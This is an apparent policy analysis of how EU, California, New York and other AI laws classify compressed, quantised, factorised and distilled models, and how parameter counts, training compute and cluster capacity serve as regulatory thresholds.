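AI laws impose duties on the developer of a particular model, so how they treat a compressed version depends on whether it counts as the same model as the original. If it does, the original's classification and risk assessment cover it too. If it counts as a new model, someone has to recalculate its training compute, and the total may fall below the threshold. The company that compressed it may also take on duties that would otherwise stay with the original developer.

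Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that there is no objective way to decide when an altered model becomes a different one. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a test, and the European Union, California and New York have not chosen the same one.

### Changes by the original developer

The European Commission treats a model as having a single "lifecycle" that starts with the large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by someone else on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission says it reads "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It does not mention factorisation or pruning, but the phrase "any subsequent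 development" is broad enough to cover both.

If the developer of the example model quantises it to 4 bits, the result is still the same model, so the developer does not have to notify the Commission again. It must update the technical documentation and include the 4-bit version in its continuing risk assessment. The copyright policy and the public summary of training data can probably stay as they are, unless recovery training adds new text. The duty to protect the model from theft also covers the 4-bit file, which is easier to copy because it is a quarter of the original's size.

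The European Commission expects more thorough risk assessments at regular intervals and before "key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". It does not specify whether releasing a compressed version is such a decision, which leaves some doubt about whether a developer must repeat its safety tests on the 4-bit version, even though compression can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, does not settle which versions form one model. The Commission uses the Code to set out the measures developers should take and the guidelines to explain the scope of their duties.

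*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) has two tests for changes to a model. Compute used for "material modifications" counts toward the model's training compute. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model above 10^26 operations. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

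A large developer could therefore write in its framework that quantisation to 8 bits is not substantial but that factorisation with retraining is. It would have to follow that rule, because the law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. If it published a report on a compressed version, the report would have to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these items covers the version's precision or running cost.

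The example model is currently too small for these duties, but that would change under AB 1, a California bill introduced in December 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to decide whether its 4-bit version was substantially modified.

### Changes by another company

A cloud company that quantises a model under contract for its developer is working on the developer's behalf, so the result stays in the original model's lifecycle. A company that downloads published weights and does the same work for itself is a downstream modifier. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of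 the original model's training compute.

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Its preamble only recognises that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. The Commission therefore drew on the EU's general product guidance, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model noticeably and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. For a model with systemic risk, it also considers that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

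The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because processing the same extra text takes more compute on a larger model. If a modifier keeps the model at its original size, a third of the training compute always corresponds to about a third of the original training tokens. For the example model, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.7 trillion tokens.

This link between compute and data no longer holds after compression. Compressing the model to 50 billion parameters halves the compute needed per token, so the modifier could train it on 13.3 trillion tokens before reaching the same limit. With a 10-billion-parameter version, the modifier could train on 67 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as were used to train the original.

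Suppose a company factorises the example model, halving its parameters to 50 billion, and retrains the result on 100 billion tokens. The retraining takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^11, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.25 percent of the original training compute and less than a hundredth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that would make the company a provider. The company could still have duties for any AI system it builds with the model, but not for the model itself.

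The original developer keeps its duties for the example model, though it may never have seen the factorised version. The Commission's reasoning implies that a developer can foresee the effects of modifications below the one-third threshold. This is doubtful for factorisation, because the damage depends heavily on the method and on how much recovery training follows. No company has a clear duty to test the version the public uses.

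The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that the factorised model has changed significantly even though factorising it took little compute. A company that factorised the model badly would be at greater risk of such a decision than one that preserved its quality, because the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, not whether it improved.

Critics also point out that small amounts of compute can change a model a great deal. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) reports an objection by Hacker and Holweg that the rule may miss knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal values while it runs. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the one-third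 threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

A company that does become a provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model has it too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess that risk.

### When the original compute is unknown

Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so a modifier may be unable to calculate a third of them. If it cannot estimate the total either, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

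- original model with systemic risk: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- any other general-purpose model: 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

For the example model, the substitute is only slightly stricter than the true limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is much larger for models without systemic risk. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that knows this total can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, but only a sixtieth as much if it doesn't know the total.

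If both companies factorised that model to 50 billion parameters and retrained it on 120 billion tokens, each would use 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Only the company that did not know the model's original training compute would become a provider. Publishing the training compute of an open model therefore benefits the companies that compress it.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its compute total includes the original training run, so a factorised frontier model is probably still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" to train a model. A company that uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP to modify someone else's model has not used 10^26 operations itself, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

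### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because the student model can learn from the teacher without inheriting any of its parameters. Suppose a 50-billion-parameter student starts with random parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens that the example model generated privately. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24, for a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half the European threshold.

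When the same company develops both the teacher and the student, two European Commission rules suggest different answers. The Commission lists distillation as a way to continue developing a model within one lifecycle, which suggests that the student is a version of the example model and shares its classification. But its counting rules exclude the compute used to train a teacher. If the student has its own total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it looks like a separate model below the threshold.

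The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission probably wanted to avoid counting the same training twice when a model learns from an earlier copy of itself. The wording cannot mean that a developer may subtract the example model's pre-training from its total by distilling that model, because compute that directly updates a model's parameters always counts.

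One way to reconcile the rules is to look at how the student model was initialised. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. Training a student from random weights on 10 trillion tokens fits that definition, so it could start a new lifecycle. A short distillation run to repair a factorised model does not, so the repaired model would stay in the original's lifecycle.

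This reading follows the wording of the guidelines, but it gives developers an easy way to avoid the threshold. If the developer instead pruned the example model to 50 billion parameters and then trained the pruned model by distillation on the same 10 trillion tokens, the student would inherit parameters, and the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train them would bring the total to 1.7 × 10^25. Only the pruned student would be above the threshold, even though the two students could be the same size, need the same compute to run, and have similar abilities.

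The legal position is also unclear if another company trains the student from random values, because that company could be modifying the example model or developing a new one. If it is a modifier, the compute used to generate the text should count, because the Commission uses the wider, cumulative definition of training compute when the original model has systemic risk. The total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then exceed one third of the original's training compute.

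| Treatment of the student trained from random values | Compute and limit (FLOP) | European duties |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, same lifecycle | 1.7 × 10^25, limit 10^25 | Systemic risk |
| Same developer, new model | 5 × 10^24, limit 10^25 | General-purpose only |
| Another company, modified model | 5 × 10^24, limit 4 × 10^24 | Systemic risk |
| Another company, new model | 5 × 10^24, limit 10^25 | General-purpose only |

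There are practical reasons to leave out the teacher's training compute. An outside company often cannot find out how much was used, and the total could be enormous for a model with several teachers that each had teachers of their own. But a lawmaker who wanted to cover students could refer to the teacher's classification instead of adding up compute.

Under New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, a frontier model could be one trained with more than 10^26 operations or one distilled from such a model. A distilled model counted only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains.

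Whether the clause covers the student can depend on the cost of running the teacher. Suppose the example model had been trained on ten times as much text, which would have put it above 10^26 operations without changing its size. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent of peak speed, training the student on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $4.2 million, and generating those tokens with the teacher would cost about $2.8 million. The student would be covered only if the cost of generation counted. If compression then cut the teacher's running cost to a quarter, the total would fall from $6.9 million to $4.9 million and the student would no longer be covered, even with generation counted.

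New York has since dropped the clause. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

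The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it with text that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text repeats SB 53's wording on material modifications and substantially modified versions, and its definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. From that date, a distilled student will be a frontier model in New York only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, as in California.

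### Judging a new model by its behaviour

A regulator could check whether the altered model behaves differently instead of counting compute. In a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure the difference. Under either measure, the altered model would count as new if the difference exceeded a limit, which they leave to policymakers to set.

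One measure compares what the models can do overall. Testers score both models in four cognitive domains and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

- distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

Losses count as much as gains, so a badly compressed model could be "new" merely because it is worse. Recovery training would restore what compression removed and reduce the model's distance from the original again.

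The other measure compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a statistic called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree by chance:

- similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the example model and its 4-bit version both answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. On 10 percent of the questions, only one of them is right, and each is right on half of these. They give identical answers to the rest, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for correct answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for identical wrong ones, or about 0.65. This gives a similarity of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The 10 percent is within the range that Dutta and colleagues found for quantised models.

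The two measures could lead to different decisions about the same 4-bit model, because its overall abilities are unchanged but many of its answers are different. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare overall abilities, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform and because a comparison of individual answers depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

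That preference has a drawback for compressed models. A model could keep its abilities but refuse fewer harmful requests, and the comparison would not detect the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also measuring a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do), but leave this for later work.

A model that costs less to run but behaves the same would count as the same model under this approach. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a new storage format, different chips or more efficient ways of doing the same calculations cannot create a new model if the outputs are identical. They treat quantisation, pruning and distillation separately because these can affect behaviour, so testers would have to measure their effects.

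In one passage, the paper says that a more efficient method leaves behaviour unchanged if the model also keeps "a similar pace of interaction with humans or the environment". A version that works ten times as fast might fail this condition, even if every answer is the same. The paper's detailed list of harmless changes does not repeat the condition, so it is unclear how much weight it is meant to carry.

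Neither measure accounts for the extra attempts a user can afford with a cheaper model. Testers could include these attempts by giving both versions the same budget, but the results would then depend on price as well as the model.

Testing every altered version thoroughly would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that cost less to measure, such as the amount of compute and data used to alter the model. Researchers would first have to show that these indicators predict changes in behaviour.

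Compute is probably a misleading measure of whether a compressed model is new. Rounding the example model's weights to 3 bits might take 2 × 10^17 FLOP and change many of its answers. Recovery training to make the model behave more like the original could then take 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who relied on compute would consider the repaired version more of a new model than the damaged one.

Another option is to borrow from the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, under which a change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider foresaw it and covered it in the first assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers can predict how further training on new data will change a model. Quantisation is easier to plan for, because a developer can make the 8-bit and 4-bit versions before release and test them alongside the original. Any other version, including one made by an outside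 company, would need its own tests.

### A waiting period that runs from the last change

A California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make the date of a model's last change legally important, whether or not the change created a new model. Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill on 7 December 2026, and lawmakers will consider it in 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

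Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, describe the bill's waiting period in *Analyzing SB 27*. For a set time after the weights of a frontier model last changed, a very large developer could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research or use the model's output to improve its training methods. The bill does not yet specify how long the wait would be.

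These restrictions would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including the example model, if the developer had also spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months.

Under a literal reading, the waiting period would restart for a compressed version, because quantisation, pruning and factorisation all change the weights. Better serving software can save as much money without changing any weights, so it would not restart the period.

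The original model would keep its own date, which limits the rule's effect. If lawmakers chose a 90-day wait and the developer finished training the example model on 1 June, it could use the original for AI research from 30 August. A 4-bit version made on 20 August would have to wait until 18 November. If the developer instead quantised the model on 1 June, it could use both versions from 30 August. The rule would mainly delay compression that comes later, such as factorisation with a long recovery run.

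Some software keeps the weights at 16 bits and rounds them each time it loads the model. If a literal reading also counted this rounding as a change, the waiting period could restart whenever a server did. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only changes made through training, but a developer could then use a newly quantised version for research immediately and might run more copies of it on the same chips. Lifland and colleagues think the definition of the waiting period is good but may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

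A developer could avoid the wait by using distillation. The student trained on 10 trillion tokens used at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would not be a frontier model under the bill, and its developer could use it for AI research as soon as training finished. Lifland and colleagues consider the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP one of the bill's main weaknesses. They expect a newly trained model below that level could already outperform the older, larger models that had completed a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

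## What a parameter count measures after compression

Some laws and bills describe a model by its number of parameters, which reflects only some of the savings from compression after training. Factorising the example model can halve the count. Quantising it to 4 bits cuts the memory its weights need to a quarter but leaves the count unchanged.

### Parameter counts in laws and bills

The EU AI Act uses parameter counts in several places, but a count alone never triggers duties. Under *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". In the recital, size is only one sign of generality, so a smaller model can also qualify.

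The number of parameters is also the first of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act that the European Commission must consider before it designates a model as having systemic risk. The annex gives no figure for the number of parameters, but it does give one for market impact, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* also requires developers to record a model's architecture and number of parameters, and *Annex XII* requires them to give the same information to companies that build the model into their products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this. The EU's AI Office can request the total to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and companies using the model see only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.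 The form has no entry for active parameters or bits per parameter.

Massachusetts *Bill S.31*, from 2023, came closest to a hard trigger. It would have made companies register any generative model with "a capacity of at least one billion parameters". A new draft later replaced it, according to BillTrack50. The bill defined a parameter as any value "used to control the operation or output" of a model. Read literally, the definition includes the scales that quantisation adds. With one scale for every 128 weights, the 4-bit version of the example model would have about 0.8 billion more parameters than the original.

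Under a law Russia has enacted, a "large fundamental" model must have at least a billion parameters and perform many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Passing a billion parameters probably brings few duties by itself. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the adopted text as a framework that mainly offers developers incentives. The version introduced in June placed the security duties on developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026).

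American legal texts have mostly used a parameter count as one part of a longer definition. Under Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" had to have at least "tens of billions of parameters" and perform well at dangerous tasks. The U.S. House bill *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) covers models that "generally" contain at least a billion parameters. A company would have duties only if its model also posed a significant risk, had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Federal Trade Commission could update the thresholds for users, downloads and compute, but not the one for parameters.

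Vermont lawmakers proposed a minimum parameter count and later dropped it. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards for developers* (2025) set a minimum of 10 billion parameters for dual-use models. This would have made little difference to language models, because the bill also covered generative systems of any size. The bill died in committee (LegiScan, 2025). Its lead sponsor later introduced the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), which applies a similar test of dangerous performance "regardless of the number of parameters".

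### Five ways to count

Most of these texts do not define a parameter, and engineers use the word for several different counts:

- total parameters: all the learned numbers in the model
- active parameters: those used to process any one token
- non-zero parameters: those that are not zero, for example after pruning
- stored parameters: the values in the model's file, including any scales
- effective parameters: the number an uncompressed model would need to perform equally well

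A dense model such as the example has equal total and active parameter counts, but a mixture-of-experts model has far more total parameters than active ones. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, has almost seven times as many parameters as the example model but needs only 37 percent as much arithmetic per token.

| Model or version | Total (billion) | Non-zero (billion) | Active (billion) | Memory for weights |
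|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model at 16 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 GB |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 100 | about 84 | 100 | 50 GB |
| Half the weights set to zero | 100 | 50 | 100, or 50 if the chip skips zeros | 112.5 GB |
| Factorised with r = d/4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits | 671 | 671 | 37 | 671 GB |

Quantisation lowers the non-zero count because it rounds small weights to zero. If the weights in each group of 128 follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of them round to zero at 4 bits. The chip still stores and multiplies these zeros, so the lower count saves no memory or computation. None of the laws and bills above specifies whether zeros count as parameters, so after pruning the developer could report either 100 billion or 50 billion.

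The stored count depends on the file format. Some formats pack eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit integer. If the quantised example model were stored this way, a program that counted the entries in the file would find about 13 billion, including the scales.

Developers can also change the active parameter count without changing any weights, because the number of experts used for each token is a setting. Chen and colleagues reduced it in Kimi-K2 to offset the extra arithmetic that their compression method added. Without that adjustment, a regulator who saw only the 24 percent drop in total parameters would have concluded that the model needed less computation to run, even though the arithmetic in its expert layers had increased.

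The effective count comes closest to measuring capability, but it requires a test and a standard for comparison, such as the loss formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. Suppose 4-bit rounding raised the example model's perplexity by 1 percent. The formula implies that an uncompressed model trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would need 69 billion parameters to match it. If factorisation raised perplexity by 5 percent, the effective count would be about 23 billion, less than half of the 50 billion parameters that remain.

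Small measurement errors change these results a lot, because at this size extra parameters lower the predicted loss only slightly. A different formula would also change them. An official who has already tested the model to find its effective count could use the test results directly.

### The same model with different totals

Even the total parameter count depends on how engineers store a model's weights. Two factor matrices, one 10,000 × 2,500 and the other 2,500 × 10,000, contain 50 million parameters in total. Multiplying them together gives a single matrix with 100 million parameters that produces the same outputs, apart from rounding errors.

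The count can also go down. Engineers can almost always rewrite the two factors so that a block of 2,500 by 2,500 entries in one of them has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The software can then omit those 6.25 million entries, which leaves 43.75 million. If the whole example model consisted of such matrices, its factorised version could have 100 billion, 50 billion or 43.75 billion parameters and still give the same answers.

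This would matter under a hard trigger such as the one in Massachusetts. A company could rewrite a factorised model of 1.1 billion parameters as one of 0.96 billion and avoid registration without making the model less capable. A definition could refer to the largest version the company had trained, but it would then depend on the model's history, as training compute does.

Compression is less likely to bring a model under a parameter limit when the model starts far above it. Halving the example model's parameter count would leave it at 50 times the Massachusetts limit. Extreme compression could still bring it under a higher limit, such as Vermont's proposed minimum for dual-use models. Factorising it into one-bit factors would leave about 9.5 billion parameters, just below that minimum. Compression this severe usually damages quality a lot.

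### Size and training compute

The recital's figure of a billion parameters raises the question of why the Commission uses compute for its own indicator of generality. The European Commission explains that training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, so it can set one threshold instead of two. It published estimates for eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each:

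| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion, with repeats | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| B, an image model | 1 billion | estimated from chip-hours | 10^23 |
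| H | 1 billion | estimated from chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The largest model took the least compute because its developer used fewer than 900 training tokens per parameter, while Model C's developer used about 60,000. Among the seven language models, the rank correlation between size and compute is about −0.36, so the larger models tended to have slightly less compute. Seven models of similar size are too few to show a general pattern, but they show that size and compute are not interchangeable measures.

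The estimate for Model H looks too high. The Commission multiplied 370,000 H100-hours by half the chip's peak speed. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model would need 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. The chips may have run well below half their peak speed, or the hours may include other work, such as running a teacher model for distillation.

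More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. The formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.04 for Model A and 2.18 for Model C, which would make C's perplexity about 14 percent higher. Yet only C meets the Commission's 10^23 indicator. The formula may be unreliable for C, because the researchers fitted it to models with far fewer tokens per parameter, and it omits differences in data quality and later training. But it shows how parameter count can sometimes be a better guide to performance than compute.

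Parameter count can be a poor guide to performance. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Compression adds another source of error, because a badly factorised model can have the same parameter count as a well-trained small one.

### What each count can tell a regulator

The most useful measure for storage and copying is the total number of bits, which is the number of stored values multiplied by the bits in each. It determines how much memory the weights need and how long they take to copy or steal. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying the example model takes 27 minutes at 16 bits per value and 7 minutes at 4 bits, although the total parameter count is the same.

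The number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, apart from attention, but is a poor guide to memory use. Training compute should also be calculated from active parameters. The Commission's formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models. A developer who applied it to DeepSeek-V3 would overstate the model's training compute 18-fold.

A parameter count shares two of the four advantages that Erben and colleagues list for training compute, because developers know it before release and outsiders can verify it. It tracks capability and the cost of development less well than training compute does, because it leaves out the training data. By the 6ND formula, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training it on two trillion.

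The parameter count is easy to check, which is a good reason to keep it as a disclosure. The developer already knows the exact number, so reporting it takes almost no work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can verify it in minutes, provided the rules say which count to use. Checking training compute requires the developer's records, and the Commission allows an error of 30 percent. If the weights are secret, the AI Office would need access to them to verify the count, but it can request the figure in confidence.

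A parameter count can also help officials check a compute estimate. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the size of the training data, the number of parameters and the training compute, so officials can check whether the three figures are consistent with the 6ND formula. This check can fail if the developer repeats the data. Model G's developer used the same data 164 times, so a calculation that counted the data only once would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 164.

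Factorisation can also make the check inaccurate. If the developer of the example model updated the form to show 50 billion parameters, the formula would give 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the compute actually used and below the European threshold. Officials would need the original count to explain the difference. It should still be available, because developers who sign the Code of Practice must keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

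The size ranges are less informative. If a developer factorised a 400-billion-parameter model down to 200 billion, both versions would fall in the range of 100 to 500 billion. National authorities and companies using the model would see no change on the form, even though the smaller version's weights would need half as much memory.

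## What limits on serving capacity and compute shares measure

Training compute and parameter counts describe a model. Other rules and proposals apply to the company that runs the model, and are based on its hardware, its number of users, or how it divides compute between research and customers. If the developer of the example model halved the compute needed per token, its hardware capacity would stay the same, but that hardware could serve up to twice as many tokens. If demand stayed flat, the share of compute used for research would rise even though the company did no more research.

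The table compares four quantities that such rules could use.

| Quantity | Unit | Legal example | Effect of halving inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware capacity | Operations per second | Executive Order 14110 (revoked); US chip export controls | None |
| Inference delivered | Tokens or completed tasks | No threshold in force | Up to twice as much from the same chips |
| Reach | Users | EU AI Act, Annex XIII | None at first; may grow if prices fall |
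| Share of compute | Percent | California's SB 27 (a bill) | Research share rises if demand is flat |

None of the AI laws in force in the European Union, California or South Korea sets a threshold for how much inference a company serves. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, doesn't set one either.

### Reporting large clusters

While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. That is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on operators of clusters of the same speed.

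According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the first data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since that summer, so it is probably now more than ten times the capacity named in the order.

The order placed the duty on whoever acquired or possessed a cluster, but someone else may be using it. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar warning about countries, because customers in other countries can use many AI supercomputers through cloud services.

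### What a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s can serve

At 40 percent of its rated speed, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could pre-train the example model in three and a half days. Chips usually achieve much less when they generate text. Assuming 10 percent:

- work done: 10^20 × 0.1 = 10^19 FLOP/s
- original model: 10^19 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second
- factorised model: 10^19 / 10^11 = 10^8 tokens per second

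If each user received ten 1,000-token answers a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the cluster could serve about 430 million people with the original model and 860 million with the factorised one. Its reported hardware capacity would be 10^20 FLOP/s in both cases.

The assumption that chips run at 10 percent of their peak hides the effect of memory speed. With short texts and 30 requests handled together, H100s reach about 10 percent of their peak on the original model because they spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Larger batches or smaller weights change that percentage. The table applies the earlier chip-time formula to 100,000 H100s and leaves out traffic between chips.

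| Version of the example model | Tokens per second, batches of 30 | Tokens per second, batches of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 50 million | 500 million |
| Factorised, 16 bits | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 200 million | 500 million |

In batches of 30, quantisation quadruples output because the chips read a quarter as much data, and their utilisation rises from 10 to 40 percent. In batches of 303, where arithmetic is the limit, output stays the same. A regulator who assumed a constant utilisation of 10 percent would miss the gain in the smaller batches, because quantisation leaves FLOP per token unchanged.

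The factorised model could also fall short of these figures. If it slowed down as much as Llama-3.1-8B did in Shao and colleagues' test with long answers, the cluster would produce 34 million tokens per second at a batch size of 30, which is fewer than with the original model.

Operators can use their chips more fully by assigning the two stages of a request, processing the prompt and generating tokens, to different chips. Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) describe such systems in *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference* and report that electrical power has overtaken computing capacity as the main limit on performance and cost as clusters grow. Their own system moves both chips and power between the two stages. A cluster's theoretical maximum would be the same even if it lacked the power to run every chip at full speed.

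### Why a chip has several ratings

The executive order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters but did not specify a precision. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach the threshold at 16 bits but only 50,000 at 8 bits. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds when two of every four weights are zero, which would lower the 8-bit number to 25,000.

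American export controls reduce this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 at both 16-bit precision (1,000 × 16) and 8-bit precision (2,000 × 8). Under the rules as tightened in 2023, a score of 4,800 is enough to require a licence for export to China.

This score leaves out memory speed. IFP, an American think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as an upgraded H100. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed and so the same score, but the H200 reads memory about 45 percent faster. Running in batches of 30, the original example model would generate about 73 million tokens per second on 100,000 H200s, compared with 50 million on the same number of H100s.

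Comparisons are harder between chips with different designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips are built for tensor contraction, a more general operation than multiplying two matrices. One FLOP on such a chip does more computation per unit of data than one FLOP on an ordinary GPU. Memory ratings are also hard to compare, because analysts usually look at how fast a processor can read from separate memory chips, but Groq and Cerebras build the memory into the processor itself.

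### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates growth in both the computing power of AI chips and the inference they can deliver. Its *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success caused demand to surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

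In a separate estimate, Epoch AI combined its sales data with an index of chips' inference performance to measure the capacity of all the chips sold to date. In the year to mid-2026, their capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps and often use software tools, grew 4.6-fold. On these figures, each unit of 8-bit capacity could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

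Epoch AI attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow. The 4.6-fold rise therefore mainly reflects hardware and is not an estimate of savings from compression. A company could benefit from this trend by replacing old chips with new ones of the same total FLOP/s, and its capacity as counted under a limit on rated capacity would stay the same.

Counting chips would be even less informative. The number of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined computing power doubled.

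All these figures depend on incomplete sales data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI bases its figures on companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026, global AI compute totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips' performance as a number of H100s. That is about 150 times the capacity at which the executive order required a report.

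### Users as a measure of reach

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act has two criteria based on users. The first presumes that a model has high market impact if it has 10,000 registered business users. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. The European Commission weighs these criteria only when it considers designating a model, so passing 10,000 business users does not trigger the duties automatically.

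User numbers are a reasonable measure of how many people a fault could affect, but a poor measure of the amount of inference. If 10,000 businesses each use 100,000 tokens a day from the example model, they use a billion a day in total. If each instead runs agents that use 100 million tokens a day, the total is a trillion a day, nearly a quarter of what the 10^20 FLOP/s cluster can serve at 10 percent utilisation. The number of business users counted under Annex XIII would be 10,000 in both cases.

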